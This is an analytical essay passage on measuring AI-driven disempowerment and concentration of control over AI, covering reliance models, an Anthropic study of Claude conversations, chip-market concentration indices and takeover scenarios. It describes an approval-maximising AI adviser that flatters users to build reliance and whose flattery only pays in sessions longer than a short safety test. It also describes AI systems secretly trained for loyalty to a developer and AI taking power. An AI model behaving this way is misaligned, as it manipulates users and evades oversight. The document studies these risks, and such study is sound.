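An adviser can build reliance without seeking power for its own sake. Oberman assumes that the adviser maximises users' approval, and that users who rely on it approve more. A plain answer builds no reliance. A flattering message is slightly less useful than a plain answer, which lowers approval by 0.1 at once, but it raises ε from 0 to 0.01, which adds 0.01 to approval in every later round. Each round counts for 5% less than the one before, and a memory wipe at the end of the session returns reliance to zero.

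In a session of fifteen rounds, flattery in the first round pays off in the other fourteen:

0.01 × (0.95 + 0.95² + … + 0.95¹⁴) = 0.097

Over fifteen rounds, the adviser gains less from flattery than the 0.1 it loses, so plain answers are best. A sixteenth round raises the gain to 0.102, which makes flattery worthwhile. A safety test with fifteen-round sessions would show nothing wrong, although the same adviser would flatter in slightly longer ones.

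The incentive to flatter changes abruptly, although the harm does not. In sixteen rounds, the adviser gains from flattery only once, and ε reaches 0.01. Without the memory wipe, it would gain from flattery for 64 rounds, until ε reached 0.47. Reliance measured on the first day therefore gives no useful limit on how high reliance could go. A short enough session removes the incentive, and an enforced cap on ε limits how much of the guarantee the person can lose. Neither reverses what the person has already done on the adviser's recommendation.

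### Is someone with a good adviser less powerful?

The guarantee assumes the worst possible adviser, even if the real one is kind. Suppose an adviser always recommends what the person would have done anyway. If ε is 0.6, the person still does the hard task every round, but their guarantee is only 0.4. Oberman defends this result by arguing that the person could not resist if the adviser stopped being kind. He draws on the philosopher Philip Pettit, who defines freedom as *non-domination*. On this view, a slave with a kind master is unfree, because the master could interfere at any time. Oberman's separate index of loss takes an adviser's actual good conduct into account, and on that index this person has lost nothing.

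Unlike a slave, who can't leave, many people could stop following their adviser. The guarantee doesn't account for this difference because it holds ε fixed, as if the person would keep following the adviser after it turned harmful. The table shows how many hard tasks the person would complete on average in 100 rounds if they could stop following the adviser, with ε at 0.6 and an adviser that recommends the easy task from the first round. The figures are invented.

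| What happens | Hard tasks completed |
|---|---|
| The person never notices | 40 |
| They notice after 50 rounds and work alone | 70 |
| They notice after 3 rounds and work alone | 98 |
| They notice after 3 rounds, but now succeed at only 70% of the hard tasks they try alone | 69 |

A person who follows a good adviser they could drop therefore loses little power, as long as they would soon notice if the adviser got worse and could still manage alone. The last row shows a loss that the guarantee doesn't cover. Oberman's baseline is the person as they were at the start, so it counts skills they have since lost as still available. He acknowledges this limitation.

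The worst case also ignores outside checks. Airline passengers can guarantee very little against a pilot who is determined to crash, but licences, medical examinations and a co-pilot make a deliberate crash very unlikely. For Pettit, the power to interfere is domination only if it is arbitrary, meaning that nothing forces its holder to respect the other person's interests. An adviser that answers to a court or regulator therefore dominates its users less than an unaccountable one with the same ε, even though the worst-case guarantee is the same for both. The worst case is sensible to use when choosing safeguards before anyone knows how a system will behave, but it describes poorly what the system's users can do today.

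### Losing the route but keeping the destination

How much a person loses also depends on which of their goals an analyst looks at. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, define control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. They arrange goals in levels, from broad strategic ones to everyday operational ones, and point out that an actor can control a goal without controlling the smaller goals beneath it. For example, a delivery company can get parcels delivered without deciding how its drivers steer.

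In one example, a tourist driving to the airport runs into heavy traffic. The tourist could take another road and still catch the flight, or book a later flight and save most of the holiday. If the weather at the destination is extreme, the tourist could cancel the trip and stay safe. Each choice gives up a lower goal to protect a higher one. A tourist who refuses to leave the planned route may lose the whole holiday.

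Suppose the tourist follows 90% of the turns an app recommends. At any junction, the guarantee of taking the turn they would have chosen is only 10%. But if the app began leading them away from the airport, they might notice from the road signs 19 times out of 20, switch it off and still arrive in time. Their guarantee of reaching the airport would then be about 95%. They have lost control of the route but still control the destination, though they could lose that too if they stopped reading road signs.

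Chin and colleagues classify a goal as either under control or not, and what counts as "reliably" depends on the context. To compare two drivers, an analyst would still need a number, such as each one's chance of arriving. Their definition does include the ability to set goals, which Oberman leaves for later work. An adviser might persuade someone to want a different holiday and then help them get it. The person's new goal would be fully secure, but the adviser would have influenced what they want, which is the kind of influence that concerned Lukes.

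### Disempowerment in conversations with Claude

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for signs that an AI adviser was affecting people's beliefs and values as well as their actions. In a study for Anthropic, they analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with the company's AI model, Claude, from 12 to 19 December 2025. They consider a person disempowered to the extent that the person's beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements are not really their own, or their actions don't fit their values. Losing a skill doesn't count in itself, so someone who has GPS and can no longer navigate by the stars is not disempowered.

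Since transcripts rarely reveal what someone truly values, the researchers mainly rated each conversation's *potential* for disempowerment:

- *Reality distortion*: Claude might, for example, confirm a user's delusion that the government is plotting against them.
- *Value judgement distortion*: the user lets Claude decide what is right or who is a good person.
- *Action distortion*: the user hands over personal decisions, for instance by asking for messages to a partner and sending them unchanged.

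One Claude model filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and another rated the rest on a scale from none to severe. Anthropic's summary of the study gives these approximate rates.

| Potential for | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgement distortion | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Action distortion | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

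About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with less than 1% of those on software development. Rates were also higher when users seemed vulnerable, attached to Claude, dependent on it or inclined to treat it as an authority. About one conversation in 2,500 showed severe dependence.

Potential resembles Oberman's guarantee, because it concerns what could go wrong once someone hands over their judgement. Sharma and colleagues compare it to a patient's dependence on a doctor, which exists even if the doctor never abuses it. They call a case "actualised" when there are signs that something did go wrong, such as a user regretting that they sent a message Claude wrote. They found actualised reality distortion in 0.048% of conversations (about 1 in 2,100), actualised action distortion in 0.018% (about 1 in 5,600), and no actualised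 value judgement distortion. The true rates are probably higher, since many people who regret a message never return to tell Claude, and people who still believe a delusion may see nothing to regret.

The severe rates are less certain than they look. More than 95% of the model's ratings were within one level of a human's, but even rare one-level errors could greatly inflate the severe rates. Moderate potential for action distortion was about 53 times as common as severe potential, so if the model wrongly rated 1% of the moderate cases as severe, those mistakes would account for about half of the severe total.

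The rates also don't show how many people are affected. Suppose every user has 500 conversations a year. If severe potential for reality distortion occurred at random, about a third of users would encounter it at least once a year. If each affected user had 50 such conversations, fewer than 1% of users would encounter it. Sharma and colleagues analysed conversations one at a time, so they could not tell which of these scenarios is closer to the truth, or whether anyone's reliance was growing. *LLMs as Oracles* (2026) instead collects long-term chat records that people donate. People with warmer views of AI were more likely to treat it as an authority on personal questions, although this doesn't show which came first.

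In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, moderate and severe potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. The mix of people who leave ratings may have changed, so this is weak evidence of a trend among users in general. Users also gave conversations with such potential a thumbs-up more often than average. That fits Oberman's assumption that reliance leads to approval, but it doesn't show whether the same person rates the same answer more highly as they become more reliant.

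Sharma and colleagues also examined a preference model, which scores replies during training according to what people are likely to prefer. On 360 prompts designed to invite disempowering replies, picking the replies it scored highest didn't reduce the share of disempowering ones or substantially raise it. This is mildly reassuring, but flattery that works only over many rounds wouldn't show up in a test of single replies.

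The most important thing missing from a transcript is what the person would have done without the AI. Someone who sends an angry message drafted by Claude might otherwise have sent an angrier one. Transcripts also seldom show what people did next, which researchers can find out by contacting them later. For *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 2,302 people in the UK to talk to GPT-4o for 20 minutes about their health, career or relationships, or about their hobbies as a control. Two to three weeks later, about 75% of those who had discussed personal problems said they had followed its advice, compared with about 60% of the control group. The people who had discussed personal problems had no better well-being in the long run.

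The 75% is not an estimate of ε, because some people would have done the same thing without the advice. If half of those advised would have done so, 75% implies an ε of 0.5. If 70% would have, it implies an ε of only 0.17. Researchers can't get the missing figure from the control group, because its members received different advice. They could instead randomly vary which of two options the AI recommends to people choosing between them. In Oberman's model, ε is the difference between how often people choose an option when the AI recommends it and how often they choose it when the AI recommends the other.

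## Concentrated control over artificial intelligence

An AI adviser that has a small influence on each user can have a large influence overall if hundreds of millions of people use it. Few companies can offer an adviser on that scale, because running one takes huge numbers of specialised chips, and Nvidia sells most of them.

### Squared shares and the effective number of holders

Economists usually measure concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which is the sum of the squares of all the shares:

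H = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

H is also the chance that two randomly chosen dollars of sales went to the same company. It is 1 for a monopoly and 1/k for k equal companies, so 1/H is the *effective number of holders*, the number of equal holders that would give the same H. The tenure score that put Stalin below Lenin was this index applied to years in office. The 2023 US merger guidelines treat a market as highly concentrated when H is above 0.18, equivalent to fewer than 5.6 equal companies.

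Stead and Hobbs, in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, put Nvidia's share of AI chip sales at 83% by value in the first quarter of 2026. That share contributes 0.83² = 0.69 to the index, H. The other 17% of sales would add almost nothing if split among many tiny companies, and 0.17² = 0.03 if made by a single rival. H is therefore between 0.69 and 0.72, and the effective number of sellers, 1/H, is about 1.4.

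Measured concentration depends on the unit used to calculate shares. *Nvidia's rivals, from AMD to Google* (Hindustan Times, 2026) puts Nvidia's share of the computing power shipped from April to June 2026 at 62.5% and Google's at 25.4%. These figures give a Herfindahl index (H) of about 0.46 and an effective number of suppliers (1/H) of just over two.

Some of the gap may be a real change between the two quarters, but prices also matter. The research group Epoch AI estimates both the cost and the computing power of the chips sold. Its *AI Chip Sales* values Nvidia's chips at what customers pay, but Google's at what Google pays its suppliers. In a hypothetical market where Nvidia sells one chip for $30,000 and Google pays a supplier $10,000 for one that does the same work, Nvidia has 75% of the market by value but 50% by computing power. The share by value is better for judging who earns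 the money, and the share by computing power is better for judging who can train and run AI.

### Makers, owners and users

A few large technology companies own many of the world's AI chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that at the end of 2025 Google owned about a quarter of the world's AI computing power, equivalent to five million Nvidia H100 chips. Chinese companies together owned just over 5%, not counting smuggled chips or computing power they rented abroad. Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute* puts the combined share of Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle at 71%, up from 63% in early 2024.

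These figures are enough for a rough estimate of the index H. If the four companies besides Google had equal shares and every other owner was tiny, H would be 0.25² + 4 × 0.115² = 0.12. If one of the four was nearly as big as Google, and the owners outside the top five had about 5% each, H would be 0.15. The effective number of owners is therefore about seven to nine.

Stead and Hobbs write that Amazon, Microsoft and Google control more than two-thirds of AI computing. That is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's figures, which would then leave only about 4% for Meta and Oracle combined. Meta's main AI lab alone was using about 5% of the world total, though Meta rents some of its computing.

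OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their computing from cloud companies. When Epoch AI counts computing by owner, it credits this computing to the cloud companies, much as the 2007 ownership network credited custodians with their clients' shares. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) instead estimates how much computing five leading AI developers were using in December 2025. OpenAI was using the equivalent of 1.74 million H100s, Google DeepMind 1.58 million, Anthropic 1.19 million, Meta's lab 1.00 million and SpaceXAI 0.62 million.

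| What is divided | Largest share | H | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacture of the most advanced chips | TSMC, about 90% | 0.81–0.82 | 1.2 |
| AI chip sales by value, January–March 2026 | Nvidia, 83% | 0.69–0.72 | 1.4 |
| AI chips shipped by computing power, April–June 2026 | Nvidia, 62.5% | 0.46–0.47 | 2.1–2.2 |
| Computing used by the five developers, December 2025 | OpenAI, 28% | 0.22 | 4.5 |
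| Ownership of all AI computing, end of 2025 | Google, about 25% | 0.12–0.15 | 7–9 |

The estimate for Google DeepMind could be wrong by more than half a million H100s in either direction, but this makes little difference to the index. At the top of the range, the effective number of developers falls from 4.5 to 4.1.

The choice of market makes much more difference. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that these five developers probably used less than half of the world's AI computing. Measured as shares of the world total, these developers' computing would add only about 0.02 to H. The index doesn't determine whether OpenAI's rivals are the other leading developers or everyone who uses an AI chip, so an analyst has to decide.

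### Who can cut off whom

Google and Amazon supply most of Anthropic's computing, so either could seriously harm it by withdrawing. But the cloud companies also depend on the developers. According to Business Today's *Who is really paying for the AI boom?*, the investment bank Jefferies estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together provided about 45% of Google Cloud Platform's revenue in the second quarter of 2026, 25% of Microsoft Azure's and 6% of Amazon Web Services'. Cutting them off would therefore cost Google a much larger share of its cloud revenue than it would cost Amazon. Harsanyi's costs capture this difference, which a table of market shares would miss.

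A supplier's power also depends on how quickly its customers can replace it. NDTV Profit's *Nvidia Faces A New Challenge* describes a JPMorgan report in which an AI developer said that getting models to run on chips from Nvidia's rival AMD now takes three days instead of six to 12 months, because AI does the engineering work. If Nvidia refused to supply that developer, the developer could now switch in a few days instead of most of a year, provided AMD had chips to sell. Nvidia has lost power over this customer even if its sales haven't changed yet. Its sales may change soon, since the same report puts Nvidia's share of leading developers' future computing deals at 39%, down from more than 80% in 2023–2025.

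Nvidia also has influence through its investments, though. Over three recent quarters, it spent 58% of its operating cash flow on acquisitions and stakes in other companies. Some of its customers therefore depend on it for funding as well as chips.

A customer who switches from Nvidia to AMD or Google still depends on TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures chips for all three. Hindustan Times' *The small club of AI giants* (2026) summarises a bulletin from the Bank for International Settlements that identifies TSMC as one of three chokepoints. The others are SK Hynix, which makes memory, and ASML, which makes chip-making equipment.

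The Banzhaf measure shows why a chokepoint matters. Suppose that producing AI chips takes ASML, TSMC and any one of three designers (Nvidia, AMD and Google), and that each company is equally likely to cooperate or refuse. TSMC is pivotal when ASML and at least one designer cooperate, which has a probability of ½ × ⅞ = 0.44. Nvidia is pivotal only when ASML and TSMC cooperate and both other designers refuse, a probability of ¼ × ¼ = 0.06, so TSMC has seven times as much power as Nvidia by this measure. The example overstates the gap, because AMD and Google could not quickly replace all of Nvidia's output, and TSMC could keep working for a while with the machines it already has.

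Governments can overrule any of these companies. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia market share in China falls to less than 60 percent* reports that President Trump agreed in December 2025 to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to China. Chinese companies could not order it until several months later, and then only for certain institutions and uses. Meanwhile, the Chinese government was pressing data centres to use Chinese chips. Such a sale needs both governments' consent, so each has a veto, as every state did under the Council's unanimity rule. The US House of Representatives has also passed a bill to stop Chinese companies from using restricted American chips remotely through data centres in other countries.

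If states count as the holders, the United States holds the five American companies' computing and so has at least 71% of the total. H is then at least 0.50, and the effective number of holders is at most two, compared with seven to nine when companies are the holders. The figure of two is right only if the American government can direct how the companies use their chips, and telling Google which models to train is much harder than blocking an export.

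### A proposed index of disparities in power

Researchers proposed the AI Power Disparity Index in 2025 to describe relations like these directly. Drawing on Dahl and Harsanyi, they describe A's power over B with six entries: bases, means, scope, degree (Dahl's amount of power), the cost to A and the cost to B. They account for the domain through the number of Bs.

The designers start with four groups of actors: academia, civil society, the technology sector and government. These form 12 ordered pairs, with six entries for each, so even the simplest version needs 72 entries. For the technology sector's power over academia, the bases would include money and computing, and the means would include funding research and hiring away researchers. The scope might include which topics academics study. The degree would be how much more likely academics are to study a given topic because of the companies'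 funding.

Experts from all four groups would use the Delphi method to choose the final list of actors, the indicators and the sources of data. In this method, they answer questions anonymously, read a summary of everyone's answers and answer again, repeating the process until the answers stop changing. Anonymity helps because an academic funded by a technology company may not want to contradict its representative in a meeting. The finished index would include a profile of each actor, a set of numbers for each pair of actors and a written explanation.

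The designers have published the framework and some examples, but no scores. They say the technology sector is gaining power over the other groups, citing trends such as rising private investment in AI. These trends are evidence about a base of power rather than the responses it can produce.

The proposal describes the cost to B as the cost of complying in one place and as the cost of refusing in another. For Jones, the student in Dahl's example, complying cost $200 and refusing cost $3,000. The experts will have to decide which cost is meant before they can fill in the numbers.

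The index also covers only power-over, and counts an influence only if it pushes B in the direction A wants. A company whose chatbot accidentally made users dependent would get no score for that. Neither would a company that replaced its staff with AI and could then do far more with fewer people. Yet this gain in power-to is what worries many people who write about concentrated control of AI. The index treats the technology sector as one actor, which hides the difference between Nvidia and a start-up, though the designers say the final index could list major companies separately.

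### When concentration counts as extreme

Stead and Hobbs define *extreme AI-driven power concentration* as a situation in which AI enables one actor or a small group to acquire power, they use it to severely disempower a majority of people, and the result becomes so entrenched that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse it. *Extreme power concentration*, published by the career-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours, uses a simpler test of whether a small number of people make all of the important decisions about the future.

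Both definitions turn several matters of degree into a yes or no.

| Matter of degree | Threshold for Stead and Hobbs | Threshold for 80,000 Hours |
|---|---|---|
| How many people hold the power | One actor or a small group | A small number of people |
| How much the others lose | A severe loss | Any say in important decisions |
| How many people lose it | A majority | Almost everyone |
| How reversible the loss is | Nobody can meaningfully reverse it | None, though it expects the holders to entrench themselves |

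Seizing one government would not meet either definition. The United States has about 4% of the world's people, so a group that took complete control of it would still have to disempower billions of people elsewhere. 80,000 Hours similarly points out that no single institution today makes all the important decisions, but it regards seizing a government as a possible step towards extreme concentration.

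A majority can also lack political power without anyone having concentrated it. By 80,000 Hours' count, almost six billion people live in countries without free and fair elections, but they live under many different governments.

The thresholds in Stead and Hobbs's definition can hide very large differences. In one hypothetical scenario, a group takes away nearly all political influence from 60% of the world's eight billion people and has a 10% chance of losing control each year. It lasts ten years on average, which amounts to 48 billion person-years with almost no political influence. In another, a group does the same to 40% of people but has only a 0.1% chance of losing control each year. It lasts a thousand years on average, which amounts to 3.2 trillion person-years. Neither scenario meets the definition, because the first is reversible and the second affects a minority. A researcher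 comparing policies would do better to report how much influence people lose, how many lose it and how likely they are to regain it, and to apply the thresholds afterwards.

The two definitions may also disagree about unused power. Stead and Hobbs require the group to actually disempower people. 80,000 Hours sometimes describes a few people making all the important decisions and sometimes describes them only having the power to do so. A company that could take over the world but chose not to would fit only 80,000 Hours' second description. That description is more useful for designing safeguards, because once the company used its power, it would be too late to stop it.

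### Does one kind of power bring the others?

The sociologist Michael Mann identified four sources of social power: ideological, economic, military and political. Stead and Hobbs use nearly the same four. A company that dominates AI chips is strong in one of these, economic power, and the risk that it becomes strong in the others depends on how easily economic power converts into them.

Calculating the Herfindahl–Hirschman index separately for each source of power doesn't show whether the same actor dominates them all. Suppose there are four actors and four sources, and each actor has 70% of a different source and 10% of each of the others. The index is 0.52 for every source, which is equivalent to about two equal holders. It is also 0.52 for every source if a single actor has 70% of all four and the other three actors have 10% each. But if the index is calculated from each actor's average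 share across the four sources, it is 0.25 in the first case, equivalent to four equal holders, and still 0.52 in the second.

Actors often fail to convert one kind of power into another. Mikhail Khodorkovsky was the richest man in Russia when the authorities arrested him in 2003. He spent ten years in prison and lost his oil company because his money could not protect him from a state that controlled the courts and the police.

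80,000 Hours thinks that AI would make it easier to convert one kind of power into another, through three processes that reinforce one another. Rich actors could buy political influence, people who seized a government could use it to get richer, and both could use AI to confuse the public about what was happening. It also points out that governments now have a financial reason to keep their citizens healthy and content, because workers pay taxes. If AI companies paid most of the taxes instead, that reason would disappear.

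The argument is plausible because converting one kind of power into another is usually hard without other people's cooperation. A billionaire who wants a private army has to find thousands of soldiers willing to fight, and a general who wants to run an economy needs managers and engineers. If AI could do all this work, a billionaire could buy military strength without anyone else's consent. But the new force would still have to overcome the existing army, so the order in which institutions adopt AI matters a great deal.

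### A ruler who no longer needs officers

Stead and Hobbs point out that AI could free rulers from depending on generals and officials, and company leaders from depending on directors and executives. Four of Anthropic's founders, for example, can decide most shareholder votes but still need employees to carry out the company's plans.

In the earlier example, a coup needed six of a country's eight commanders, and each of the eight had an even chance of joining. Now suppose the ruler replaces some commanders with AI systems that always obey him.

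| Commanders replaced | Chance of a coup if the rest decide separately | If the rest decide together |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14% | 50% |
| 1 | 6% | 50% |
| 2 | 2% | 50% |
| 3 | 0 | 0 |

If the officers act as a group, the first two replacements make no difference and the third removes the threat. A ruler could therefore become far more secure with less than half of his forces automated. The officers have their best chance to object before the third replacement, while their power still looks undiminished.

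His personalism score could stay the same or even fall while his real control increased. Coders look for signs such as promoting loyal officers and jailing others without a fair trial, but a ruler with few officers has little reason to do either. Kaire's measure would do better, because it gives even a united elite a score of zero if that elite controls nothing. A new index could record who can give orders to the military's AI systems, whether anyone else can countermand those orders, and how many people a ruler would need for a crackdown.

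The ruler may also now depend on an AI supplier instead of his commanders. 80,000 Hours describes how a developer might secretly train military AI systems to be loyal to itself, or how a foreign government might hack many of them at once. Copies of one AI system might all change sides together, whereas officers can defect one at a time. Power would then be even more concentrated, but the ruler would no longer hold it.

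### Three ways humanity could lose power

AI systems could also take power for themselves. *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (Bales, 2024) distinguishes three kinds of disempowerment that might result. *Domination* is illegitimate power over someone. A basketball coach who sets the training schedule with the team's consent has power over the players but doesn't dominate them. *Incapacitation* is the loss of the power to do what a good life requires, such as getting food and shelter and forming friendships. *Disenfranchisement* is humanity's loss of influence over the decisions that shape civilisation.

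The three do not always occur together. If AI systems ran the world and gave everybody a comfortable home and plenty of free time, people would be disenfranchised but not incapacitated. They would control their daily lives but nothing larger, the reverse of the tourist who lost control of the route but kept control of the destination.

Domination, incapacitation and disenfranchisement each need a different measure. Dahl's M can measure how much AI systems could change people's behaviour, but calling that domination also requires a judgement about legitimacy. Individual power, which adds up the goals a person can attain, is a suitable measure of incapacitation. Measuring disenfranchisement would require estimating how differently civilisation would develop if people wanted something else, and nobody has a practical way to do that.

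If a dictator ruled the world with an army of obedient AI systems, power would be extremely concentrated. Humanity would still not be disenfranchised in Bales's sense, because he counts the whims of a single human ruler as human influence. This definition suits his subject, AI systems taking power from people, but it means that a low level of disenfranchisement doesn't show that most people have any say.

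Bales mostly assumes that AI systems will gain substantial power and asks what would follow. He concludes that the most radical losses would require AI to become extremely powerful and that the case for expecting this is still speculative.

Jan Kulveit and colleagues argued in 2025 that people could also lose influence gradually, without any takeover, as AI replaces them in the economy, culture and government. They distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people's share of power shrinks even if they become better off, from absolute disempowerment, in which people can do less than before and could eventually struggle to meet basic needs.

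Suppose workers receive 60% of an economy's income, and AI then makes the economy 20 times larger while cutting their share to 6%. If the economy started at 100, their income doubles from 60 to 120, and they can buy twice as much of anything that factories can make more of. But the owners' income rises from 40 to 1,880, so workers will be outbid for land in the centre of a city, and perhaps for politicians' attention. A smaller share of income can therefore leave workers with less of anything in fixed supply, even when their income rises.

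The Herfindahl–Hirschman index can't detect an absolute loss, because it depends only on shares. If a disaster destroyed half of every company's chips, the index would stay the same.

### How many people should hold power?

*The value of moral diversity*, by the research organisation Forethought, suggests that roughly ten thousand to a million holders of power would be best for the long-run future. The estimate assumes that one moral view is correct, that a future with twice the resources put to good use is twice as good, and that the holders differ from one another as much as randomly chosen people do.

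In the first model, AI has made it possible to settle space, and the holders of power bid for the resources there. A few of them, called bodhisattvas, want to use as many of these resources as possible in line with the correct moral view. Some rivals want the same resources for an incompatible purpose. Everyone else cares mainly about what happens nearby, so the bodhisattvas and rivals divide the distant galaxies. If there are B bodhisattvas and R rivals, the future achieves B/(B + R) of its possible value.

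Suppose one person in 10,000 is a bodhisattva and one in 10,000 is a rival. With N holders, the chance that at least one is a bodhisattva or a rival is 1 − 0.9998ᴺ. When that happens, the bodhisattvas get half the resources on average, so the expected value is ½ × (1 − 0.9998ᴺ). Forethought also considers "destroyers", any one of whom would ruin everything. The last column below assumes one person in a million is a destroyer.

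| Holders of power | Expected value without destroyers | With destroyers |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 9% | 9% |
| 10,000 | 43% | 43% |
| 100,000 | 50% | 45% |
| 1 million | 50% | 18% |
| 10 million | 50% | almost 0 |

When there are few holders, adding one mainly raises the chance of including a bodhisattva, but a large group almost certainly has one already, so each extra holder mostly adds a risk of including a destroyer. On these figures, the best number of holders is about 26,000. It rises only from about 5,500 to 50,000 as destroyers become rarer, from one person in 10,000 to one in 100 million. It depends much more on how common bodhisattvas and rivals are. If each made up one person in a million, as destroyers do in the table, the best number would be about 550,000. Forethought's range for bodhisattvas runs from one person in four to one in a million.

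A second model concerns goods that everybody values a little, such as preventing suffering far away. Suppose each person values a dollar spent on such a good a thousandth as much as a dollar spent on a private project. If 1,000 people contribute a dollar each, each person gives up $1 of private spending and gets 1,000 × $0.001 = $1 of value from the shared good. With more than 1,000 people, they all gain. Forethought thinks such valuations could be as low as a millionth, so it sees benefits from adding power holders up to about a million. The model requires a government or an enforceable agreement, because each person would do better if only the others paid.

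Forethought also expects people to reflect better on their values when equals disagree with them. Most of this benefit comes from having ten to a hundred power holders instead of one, since a lone dictator may hear only from flatterers. Having more holders, up to about 10,000, might add some benefit by including rare moral views.

A million people is only about one in 8,000 of the world's population. The models leave out whether such an arrangement would be fair, how the holders got their power, and whether ruthless people would be more likely to get it. For these reasons, Forethought's best guess is higher than the range its models produce.

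The models also measure a group by its number of members, which overstates how diverse real groups are. If a company's 10,000 employees seized power and mostly shared one outlook, they might bring no more variety than a few dozen people chosen at random. Counting members also assumes that they hold equal power. If one of 10,000 holders had half the power and the rest shared the other half equally, the effective number of holders would be four. The models are therefore better evidence that rule by a handful of people would be bad than that any particular number would be best.

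The destroyers example is a simple version of the argument that safety requires some concentration of power. If AI lets anyone with access to it design a deadly virus, limiting access to fewer people reduces the chance of disaster. A single leading developer could also slow down to test its systems, while several close rivals might each skip tests to stay ahead. 80,000 Hours says one of the main arguments against its own position is that concentrated power might reduce other risks from AI.

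The argument for concentrated control is strong for a technology that one person could use to kill millions. It is much weaker for letting a few people decide everything else, because people can have a say without being able to act alone. Suppose a million people hold power, and each has a one-in-a-million chance of being a destroyer. The chance of at least one destroyer is 63%. If every dangerous action required two holders acting together, disaster would require at least two destroyers, and the chance of that is 26%. If it required five, the chance would be 0.4%, with all million people still holding power.
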